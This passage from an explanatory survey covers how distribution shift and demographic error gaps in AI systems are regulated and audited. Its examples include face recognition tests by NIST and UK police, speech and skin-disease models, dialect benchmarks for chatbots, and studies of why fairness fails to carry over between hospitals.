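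The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* created no new duties, and it states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. A year later, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* (2026), a systematic review, still listed monitoring after deployment among four critical regulatory gaps for AI in American hospitals. In a national sample it cites, 58.1% of hospitals did any such monitoring in 2024, and most of those that did had no continuous drift detection.

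The European Union has written its requirements into law. Three articles of the AI Act bear on natural shift in high-risk systems:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take into account the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires.
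- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A separate paragraph covers attempts by unauthorized outsiders to exploit weaknesses, and names adversarial examples and poisoned training data.
- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

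A new scanner at Hospital B would fall under the paragraph on errors, and an altered X-ray under the one on attacks. A developer therefore can't meet the requirement on errors just by showing that its model resists attacks. The articles set no minimum accuracy or required number of labelled cases. But Article 72 is about performance, so a developer that only checked whether the inputs had changed would arguably not comply with it.

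These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses the Act names, such as hiring and credit scoring. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which in the Act as adopted in 2024 include medical devices.

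The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), a simulation study with retinal photographs, describes this as an advantage because shift tests require technical knowledge of the product that an outside auditor may lack. However, the manufacturer usually doesn't have the patients' later diagnoses, which are in the hospital's records. Without the hospital's help, a manufacturer may be able to tell that the photographs have changed, but not whether its system now misses more disease.

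## Audits that report error by demographic group

A model can perform well on average but badly for one group, as with the toxic-comment classifier in WILDS. To look for such groups, an auditor runs one fixed system on labelled samples from several groups and compares the error rates. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in a specified error rate. If a speech recognizer gets 10% of words wrong for one group and 25% for another, the fairness gap in word errors is 15 percentage points.

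Auditors don't need to see a model's code or training data, so outsiders can audit commercial products. But they have to choose which kind of error to report, and that choice matters a lot, for example in face recognition.

### Face recognition

The best-known early audit is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

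A year later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Companies could evidently close much of the gap within about a year, and the three that did had been publicly named.

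Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. A face recognition program compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. Its errors are false matches, which link photographs of different people, and false non-matches, which fail to link photographs of the same person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs that developers send it. In 2019, NIST reported that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend heavily on photograph quality, so a photographer who underexposes dark skin can create a gap between groups. It adds that false match rates differ between groups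 even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the program on too few faces from some groups.

For its current figures, NIST sets each program's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%, then measures the rate in each group by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) summarizes the results from September 2026. West Africans had the highest false match rate of any regional group in 97.3% of programs. Women had a higher rate than men in 98.8%, and people aged 65 or over had the highest rate of any age group in 98.2%.

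Programs differ much more in the size of the gap than in its direction. NIST measures the size with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every group has the same false match rate and approaches 1 if one group has nearly all the false matches. The median program scored 0.62 and the most even one 0.25. An accurate program can still have uneven errors. Two programs that had just entered the top five for matching travellers' photographs at the border scored 0.68 and 0.73, both worse than the median.

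The errors have become rarer. Programs from Cognitec, a German company, have their highest false match rate for West African women aged 65 or over. That rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with a 2024 version, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (2025). This narrows the gap between groups in percentage points, but the ratio between them stays the same if every group's rate falls by the same factor. The 0.5% rate is still more than 150 times the overall false match rate at which NIST sets the threshold.

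### Searching a database for a face

When a program searches a whole database, each group's false alarms also depend on the database's demographic makeup. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database produced about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches occur mostly within a group, that difference in numbers would account for a factor of 3.4, leaving a factor of about 60 unexplained. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for European women, even though the database held only 10,675 West African women. In a third example, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women.

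British police search about 19 million custody pictures in the Police National Database, using a Cognitec program from 2020. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this program on 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. The test database held about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

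With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was practically no gap. A threshold produced large ones:

| Group | Correct match found, threshold 0.9 | False alarm, threshold 0.9 | Correct match found, threshold 0.8 | False alarm, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
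| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At the strict threshold, the program missed Black men most often. At the looser one, it found nearly everyone but raised false alarms in one in ten searches for Black women who weren't in the database. The ratios are uncertain because the White rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false alarm in about 1,600 searches, and a second would have doubled it. But the gap of more than five points between Black and White volunteers is far too large to be chance.

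A false alarm can harm the person whose custody picture the program returns, because police may investigate them. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate in searches that had no correct answer. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches from each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, 9% were Black women and 29% were White men. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the program's bias does.

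That is true of the totals, but the reweighted figures still show a large disparity. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests and White men for 69%. Black women's share of the wrong candidates was therefore about nine times their share of the searches, while White men's share of the wrong candidates was less than half their share of the searches.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, states in its *Summary* (2025) that the setting police use finds the correct match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false alarms were large. Biometric Update reports in *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) that police raised the threshold after the laboratory's findings in 2024, which reduced both false and correct matches. They lowered it again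 in November 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office says a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match. Government inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting, but they could not establish whether the program's bias had led to any wrongful arrests. A replacement program from another company, Idemia, can be highly accurate at settings with no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test. This result is encouraging, but a test with few people in each group can miss a real gap.

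The laboratory's test also differed from police work in ways that limit how well it can predict results there. Its photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, whereas police often start with a frame from a security camera. Its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database offers more chances of a false match.

Police in Essex used a Corsight system that scans the faces of people walking past a camera, and its accuracy depended heavily on the test conditions. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified 89% of the people on a watchlist in a National Physical Laboratory test, but only 50.7% at the same threshold in a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors. In the laboratory test, it identified 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, a difference that was not statistically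 significant. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) reports that in the Cambridge experiment, the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. The Cognitec program showed the opposite pattern at its strict threshold, so the gap in one program does not reliably predict the gap in another.

### Speech recognition

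The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

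The Black speakers came from North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC, while the white speakers came from California, so the comparison mixes race with region. The recordings also came from separate interview projects. Differences in word choice did not explain the gap, which was equally large when the researchers compared short phrases that both Black and white speakers had said. This suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary.

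More recent methods learn from large amounts of recorded speech without transcripts. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested four such models in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, which many Black Americans speak. All four models did worse on AAVE than on mainstream American English. They also made more errors on utterances with more features of the dialect, so differences in recording equipment are less likely to explain the whole gap. But these are research models, so the results don't show whether the five companies have narrowed the gap in their own systems.

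### Skin disease

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, collected 656 photographs of skin conditions from 570 patients at Stanford's clinics. A laboratory had examined tissue from every patient, so the labels did not depend on a doctor's impression of the photograph. They used the photographs to test three programs that distinguish malignant from benign conditions:

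| Program | AUROC, lightest skin | AUROC, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three programs performed poorly even on light skin. The researchers had matched patients with light and dark skin on characteristics such as age and sex, so these can't explain much of the gap in performance between them. When the researchers trained the programs further on some of the new photographs, the gap closed. This is better evidence about the cause than the audit, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result. It suggests that the programs had seen too few examples of this kind, although the gap could reappear on another clinic's photographs.

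An accurate program can also widen the gap in how well doctors diagnose different groups of patients. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked 389 dermatologists and 459 general practitioners to diagnose diseases from photographs. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a program designed to be fair across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third. But they also widened the gap between light and dark skin among the general practitioners, which an audit of the program alone would not have revealed.

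### Household objects

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial image-recognition services on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 264 homes across 54 countries. The services were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with estimated monthly incomes below $50 than for homes with incomes above $3,500. They were 15 to 20 points less accurate on photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on photographs from the United States.

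Part of the reason is that objects with the same name can look different. Soap may be a bar on a dish in one home and a pump bottle in another. The surroundings differ as well, and a model that has learned to use a tiled sink as a cue for recognizing a toothbrush loses that cue in a home without a tiled sink.

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models and found that accuracy differed by 7 to 20 percentage points between world regions, even for CLIP models. The gap has grown as models have improved, and was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. A weak model has low accuracy everywhere, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap can then widen even as accuracy rises in every region, if it rises faster on photographs from rich countries.

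### The same task in another dialect

Speakers of different dialects usually ask a chatbot different questions, which makes its error rates for each group hard to compare. In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming from seven existing tests, including GSM8k. Their benchmark, ReDial, contains both versions of each problem, which have the same answer. Almost all the models they tested, from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, did significantly worse on the AAVE versions.

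Pairing the questions also makes a small gap easier to detect. Suppose a model solves both versions of 840 out of 1,200 problems, only the standard version of 90, and only the AAVE version of 50. It scores 77.5% in standard English and 74.2% in AAVE. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,200 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, and the gap of 3.3 points could plausibly be chance. Because the problems are the same, only the 140 that the model solves in just one version contribute to the gap. The standard error falls to 1 point, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

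The pairs rule out the difficulty of the underlying problem as a cause, which none of the other audits does so completely. Other causes remain possible, since a rewritten problem can become longer or less clear, and someone paid to put a textbook exercise into dialect may not write it as they would write to a chatbot. Like ThinkBench, ReDial is closer to a synthetic shift than to a natural one.

Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to five dialects of English in *EnDive*. A language model produced the translations, guided by examples from native speakers, and human judges rated their quality. The five models tested did consistently worse on the dialect versions than on standard American English. But *EnDive* excludes translations that were nearly identical to the original, and users often write sentences that hardly differ from standard English, so the average gap in use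 may be smaller. Both benchmarks measured models at only one point in time, so neither can show whether the gap is closing.

### What a gap can't reveal about its cause

Any of these gaps could have several causes at once. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes three ways medical imaging datasets can differ between groups. Patients in one place may be scanned at a later stage of disease, when it looks different. A disease may be more common in one group, for example because of unequal access to healthcare. Or the labels may be less reliable for one group, as when software extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would reproduce all three differences, and each needs a different remedy.

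An accuracy gap between groups measured at only one site doesn't show that a distribution shift widened it. If a model moved from Hospital A to Hospital B is 95% accurate for one group and 85% for another at Hospital B, the gap may have been 10 points at Hospital A too, with both groups losing the same amount of accuracy in the move. Finding out whether one group lost more requires measuring both groups at both hospitals.

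### A gap that the best possible model would have

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the groups' data differ, even a model that outputs the true probability of the outcome for every input will generally have a gap between groups. More training data could not improve such a model.

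Here is an invented example. A hospital's model sorts patients into three types, and the true risk of disease for each type is the same in both groups. The model knows these risks exactly and answers "sick" when the risk is at least 50%:

| Type of patient | True risk | Model's answer | Chance of error | Share of Group 1 | Share of Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 5% | healthy | 5% | 80% | 50% |
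| Borderline | 40% | healthy | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Clearly sick | 95% | sick | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% in Group 1 and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19% in Group 2. Sensitivity also differs, with the model finding 54% of the sick patients in Group 1 and 34% in Group 2. Yet no model with the same inputs could be more accurate for either group, because this one already gives the more likely answer for every type of patient.

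An engineer could still make the accuracies equal by making the model worse for Group 1, which would not help the patients in Group 2. Jones and Glocker call this "levelling down", a term from earlier work, and warn that some methods for making models fair have this effect.

The model is still perfectly calibrated in both groups, because 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk are sick, whichever group they belong to. Pfohl and colleagues explain the conflict between these measures with an older result. If a disease is more common in one group, a model that fits both groups well will tend to be calibrated in each, but its error rates among sick and among healthy patients will generally differ between the groups.

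### Equal scores from a biased sample

The opposite mistake is to take equal scores as proof that a model works equally well for both groups. Suppose the hospital can audit the model only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and five out of six borderline patients in Group 2 never return for the confirming test. Of every 100 patients in Group 2, the audit includes the 50 clearly healthy ones, the 10 clearly sick ones and only about 7 of the 40 borderline ones. Borderline patients make up 10% of this sample, the same share as in Group 1. Measured accuracy is 91.5% for both groups, although the model is right for only 81% of all patients in Group 2.

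The model's risk estimates are still correct in that example because whether patients return depends on their type and group, not on whether they are sick. Pfohl and colleagues show that the problem is worse when selection also depends on the outcome. Suppose half the sick borderline patients in Group 2 are missing from the records, but none of the healthy ones. Out of 100 such patients, 20 sick and 60 healthy ones remain, so the risk appears to be 25% instead of 40%. A model trained on these records would learn 25%, and an audit on the same records would find it calibrated. More records of the same kind would not reveal the error, so the auditor has to know why patients are missing.

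### Comparing reweighted groups

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state their assumptions about how the groups differ, then compare the groups with that difference held constant. They recommend reporting this comparison alongside the usual scores by group.

The calculation resembles importance weighting between hospitals. To compare Group 2 with everyone, the auditor gives each patient in the whole population a weight proportional to the probability that a patient of that type belongs to Group 2. If the groups are equally large, this probability is 38% for clearly healthy patients, 80% for borderline ones and 50% for clearly sick ones. The weighted population then has Group 2's mix of 50%, 40% and 10%. The remaining difference is

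T = accuracy in Group 2 − accuracy in the reweighted population

In the example, both are 81%, so T is zero and the different mix explains the whole gap.

The result changes if the groups also differ in their risks. Suppose borderline patients in Group 2 have a 70% risk, while the model still estimates 40% and classifies them as healthy. Accuracy in Group 2 is now 69%. In the reweighted population it is 71.4%, so T is −2.4 points, and the mix no longer explains the whole gap. T is small because four out of five borderline patients in that population come from Group 2. If Group 2 were compared with Group 1 alone, reweighted to Group 2's mix, the difference would be 12 points. T is therefore better for testing whether an unexplained gap exists than for measuring its size.

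What to hold constant depends on the assumption:

| Assumed difference between the groups | Hold constant |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs (covariate shift) | The inputs |
| Only how common the disease is (label shift), with a model that doesn't use group membership | The true label |
| Any other, with a model that gives the correct risk for each group | The model's risk score |

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between groups when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with otherwise the same recorded inputs had different chances of being insured depending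 on their group. The reason is unclear, since the census may leave out a variable such as savings or local rules.

The method also doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one. In the first example, a model that answers "healthy" for every patient has an accuracy of 82.5% in Group 1 and 72% in Group 2. This gap of 10.5 points is the same as the best possible model's. After reweighting, T is again zero, because the model makes the same mistakes on the same types of patient in both groups. A hospital that looked only at T would not learn that this model never finds a sick patient.

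### When an explained gap is still a harm

Critics of such explanations can reply that a statistical cause for the gap doesn't help a patient in Group 2 whose disease goes untreated. Even the best possible model misses 66% of the sick patients in Group 2 and 46% of those in Group 1. Pfohl and colleagues accept much of this. They assume in their analysis that predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves fairness, but warn against taking this for granted. They judge fairness by what happens to people when someone acts on the model's output, and note that even an accurate model can make disparities worse.

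Jones and Glocker argue that every measure of fairness involves an ethical judgment about which causes of a difference are acceptable. If Group 2 has more borderline cases because its members are younger and their disease is at an earlier stage, a hospital may reasonably accept a lower score. If the cause is older scanners at their clinics, holding the inputs constant is the same calculation, but it removes the source of the unfairness from the comparison.

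The hospital can also change what it does with the scores. If it treats everyone with a risk of at least 40%, it finds 91% of the sick patients in Group 2 and 77% of those in Group 1, which reverses the gap. But it also flags 34% of the healthy patients in Group 2, compared with 8% in Group 1. Better information would help more. If an extra blood test could settle borderline cases with only a 5% chance of error, accuracy would rise to 95% in both groups. With the original inputs, a model could have closed the accuracy gap only by getting worse for Group 1.

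## Studies of why one group loses more than another

A simple identity links a change in the fairness gap to the separate losses of the two groups. If e₁ and e₂ are the groups' error rates, measured at both hospitals, then

(e₁ − e₂ at B) − (e₁ − e₂ at A) = (change in e₁) − (change in e₂)

where each change is the rate at B minus the rate at A. Suppose Group 1's error rises from 10% to 16% and Group 2's from 8% to 9%. The gap grows from 2 points to 7, and this growth of 5 points is Group 1's rise of 6 minus Group 2's rise of 1.

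This is arithmetic, so it holds for every model and every kind of shift, but it doesn't show the cause. The calculation measures losses in percentage points, so if both groups' errors double, from 5% and 10% to 10% and 20%, the gap doubles too, even though both groups' errors grew by the same proportion. It also needs a lot of data because it combines four estimates. With 1,000 patients behind each estimate and error rates around 20%, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 5 points.

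### A chest X-ray model that became worse for women

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied this identity to a model that decides whether a chest X-ray is free of abnormal findings. They trained it on CheXpert, a collection of 222,792 images from Stanford, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, which has 357,167 images from Boston. They counted how often the model gave a false "no finding" result, meaning that it labeled a sick person healthy.

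At Stanford, the rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap between the sexes to 3.2 points. The model did worse for both sexes in Boston, but the increase was about five times as large for women. The average rose by roughly 2 points, which would not show this difference.

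The figures are slightly inconsistent. The gap should have changed by 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.1 points, but adding that to the article's Stanford gap of −0.1 gives 3.0, not 3.2. The earlier preprint has the same numbers. The most likely explanation is a switched sign, since the figures agree if −0.1 means men minus women and 3.2 means women minus men. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Fairness at home and fairness elsewhere

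One model's results could be due to chance, so Yang and colleagues also trained 3,456 models on the Boston images. They trained one for each combination of four diagnoses, four ways to group patients (by age, race, sex, or race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. They then tested the models on five other collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

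Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, consistent with earlier comparisons of many models. Fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and grouping, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by race and sex.

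Part of the reason may be statistical. A better model usually makes fewer errors in both groups, and subtracting one error rate from the other cancels out this shared improvement. The remaining difference is smaller and noisier than overall performance, so it is harder to predict from one place to another.

A developer who has no data from the new site still has to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing one, using only models whose AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best ordinary model. They tested each rule in 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and grouping. One rule was to choose the model with the smallest gap in Boston, and another was to choose the model that encoded the least demographic information. They measured this information by freezing each model's internal features and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, race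 or sex from them. On average, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at the new sites than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ overstates the evidence for this rule. A rank test comparing two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the test must have treated the 1,000 random resamples of those results as if they were separate observations. The average difference may well be real, but 42 overlapping settings, all with models trained in Boston, can't establish it with anywhere near that certainty.

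### Testing what changed between the United States and Colombia

The identity shows which group lost more, but not what changed in the data. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) designed tests to find what changed. They started with a model that uses up to six photographs of a case to classify it as one of 26 common skin conditions or "other". The training data were 12,024 cases that patients at 17 sites in two US states had sent to a remote dermatology service.

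The researchers counted the model as right if the correct condition was among its top three answers. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on new US cases and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The two test sets were about the same size (1,924 US cases and 1,843 Colombian cases), so sample size is unlikely to explain the increase.

Comparing the two sets of data variable by variable would be misleading, because a change in one variable can cause a change in another. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 4% of older patients have psoriasis in both countries. If 80% of US patients and 40% of Colombian patients are young, psoriasis makes up 8.8% of US cases and 6.4% of Colombian ones. The disease mix looks different only because the age mix is different. Schrouff and colleagues separate the two with conditional-independence tests, which work as follows:

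1. Draw a causal graph of the task. In this one, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect what the photographs look like.
2. Compare age and sex directly, since nothing else in the graph causes them.
3. For every other variable, reweight the patients so that its causes have the same distribution in both countries. A classifier that predicts the country from those causes supplies the weights. In the psoriasis example, giving younger and older patients equal total weight makes the rate 7% in both countries, so the difference disappears.
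4. Compare the reweighted averages, and repeat this on many random resamples of the data. A significant difference that remains means that the move changed the variable directly.
5. For photographs, compare the model's outputs instead of the pixels, as Rabanser and colleagues did to detect shift.

When the researchers compared random halves of the same data, the tests raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as they should.

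All three parts of the data differed between the United States and Colombia. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data, while the mix of sexes was similar. Three of the 27 categories of condition differed in frequency even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, the US data had more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data had more actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin caused by sun damage. The photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Older women with one group of skin growths, for instance, had a median of three photographs per case in the United States and five in Colombia.

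These results matter because each measure of fairness carries over only if a particular part of the data stays the same. Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group. Equalized odds means that it has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. Schrouff and colleagues list these conditions:

| Measure | Carries over if the new place has the same |
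|---|---|
| Error among patients with the same inputs | Relation of label to input |
| Demographic parity gap | Inputs within each group |
| Equalized odds gap | Inputs among patients with the same group and label |

None of these conditions held in Colombia. The tests show that each part of the data had changed, but not how many of the 12.86 points came from each change, and an age difference of four years might account for hardly any of them. The result also depends on the causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues assumed that the condition determines the photograph, but their labels are only a stand-in for the true diagnosis. If a dermatologist labelled a case partly from the photographs, some of the influence runs from photograph to label.

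### Intensive care: a repair that worked only at home

Schrouff and colleagues also studied a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units at a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from the same hospital's two heart units. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units but among the better served in the heart units, even though the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places. Evaluators who report only the size of the largest gap can miss such a reversal, so they should also report which group does worse.

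The tests found direct changes in age and sex (50% of patients were men in the general units and 65% in the heart units), existing illnesses and treatments. After adjusting for their causes, the tests found no direct changes in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. A test with too few patients can miss a change, so the relations between these variables and their causes may still have changed. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that most of the changes come from the reason for admission, which the data do not include.

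They then adjusted the model's outputs to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the heart units the adjustment widened the gap to 11.4 points. Another remedy, using only variables whose relations are known to be stable, would have left the model with no variables.

The studies so far are much better at showing that groups' losses differ than at showing why. At least five mechanisms could be responsible, and some have stronger evidence than others.

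### Too few training examples

A model has less to learn from if a group supplied few records. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive an upper limit on the resulting error. Let λ be the weight that training gives to a minority group, π the group's share of patients at the new place, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of minority and majority records. Compared with the best model for the new place, the expected extra error is at most

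C₁ · (λ − π)² + C₂ · [λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀]

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the task and the training method. The first part is the cost of training for the wrong mix of groups. The second is the cost of having few records.

Suppose a hospital has 900 majority records and 100 minority records, and the minority will make up 30% of patients at the new site. Setting λ to 0.3 makes the first term of the limit zero. In the second term, the minority contributes 0.09/100 = 0.0009 and the majority contributes 0.49/900 = 0.0005, so the minority records, a tenth of the data, account for more than 60% of the total. The λ that minimizes the limit on average error therefore lies between the training share of 10% and the new share of 30%, which gives the minority less weight than its share of patients at the new site.

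The proof gives only an upper limit on the minority's error, so the actual error could be low, and it covers simple methods such as regularized logistic regression, not deep networks. Experiments give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Larrazabal and others, which reported that an imbalance between the sexes in medical images produces biased classifiers. In the skin disease audit by Daneshjou and others, further training on some of the new photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

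Having fewer training examples from one group explains why a gap exists better than it explains why the gap widens when a model moves to a new hospital. If only the proportions of the groups change, each group's error stays the same, and so does the gap. The gap can widen when the new hospital has more patients of a kind that was rare in training. Suppose only 1% of Hospital A's patients have a pacemaker, so the model trains on 90 such patients from the majority group and 10 from the minority. Among these patients, a certain shadow means pneumonia 40% of the time in both groups, so the best answer is "no pneumonia". A model that takes a majority vote among each group's examples would have a 3% chance of learning the wrong answer for the majority and a 27% chance for the minority. The wrong answer raises the error from 40% to 60%.

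At Hospital A, such mistakes hardly affect either group's average error. If 30% of patients at Hospital B have pacemakers, these mistakes add an average of 1.6 points to the minority's error and 0.2 to the majority's. This mechanism is plausible, but neither the Boston nor the Colombian result shows that it operated there.

### A shortcut that works mainly for the majority

In ordinary training, a model learns a shortcut if it helps on average, and the average depends mostly on the majority group. In the portable-scanner example, suppose the majority makes up 90% of patients, and the type of scanner matches the diagnosis for 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Predicting from the scanner is then correct for 91.5% of all patients, while predicting from the shadow on the lung is correct for 80% of each group. The model therefore learns to use the scanner, which makes its accuracy for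 the minority 20 points lower than if it had used the shadow.

If the shortcut drops to 50% for everyone at Hospital B, the majority loses 45 points, the minority loses 10, and the gap between them disappears. The minority loses more than the majority only if the shortcut gets worse mainly for the minority.

Yang and colleagues studied a related possibility, that models use a patient's demographic group itself as a shortcut. Models that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps in error rates between groups when tested on data from the same source as their training data. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models predicted "no finding", and 0.59 for sex when they predicted collapsed lungs. But a model may encode a patient's age without using it. It may also use age for good reason, if a disease is more common in older people. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible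 model would then generally have unequal error rates.

The researchers also tested whether differences in disease frequency explained the gaps. They rebalanced the test set so that every combination of age and race was equally common and had the same rate of disease. This reduced some gaps, but significant ones remained. The error rate among sick patients doesn't depend on how many patients are sick, so the rebalancing probably helped mainly by giving the racial groups the same mix of ages. The result rules out disease frequency as the full explanation, but it doesn't prove that the remaining gaps come from shortcuts.

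Changing the training method provides stronger evidence. In this study, DANN, which makes the internal features of different groups hard to tell apart, hid the demographic group instead of the hospital. Of the six training methods, it had the smallest average gaps at the new sites. This experiment gives some support to the idea that demographic information contributes to these gaps, although hiding a patient's age can also remove medical information related to age. It is still an inference that a shortcut that suited the majority was responsible.

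Removing this information also has a drawback. DANN and Group DRO could close a 20-point gap between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart with almost no loss of AUROC, but for "no finding" results, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age). A hospital that reads the model's output as a probability could therefore treat the groups less equally.

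### A change that falls mainly on one group

A shift can also affect one group more because it changes that group's data more. The model needn't treat anyone differently for this to happen. Suppose a skin model is right about 90% of eczema cases and 60% of actinic keratosis cases, whatever the patient's age:

| | Older patients | Younger patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with actinic keratosis at A | 10% | 2% | |
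| Accuracy at A | 87% | 89.4% | 2.4 points |
| Share with actinic keratosis at B | 40% | 2% | |
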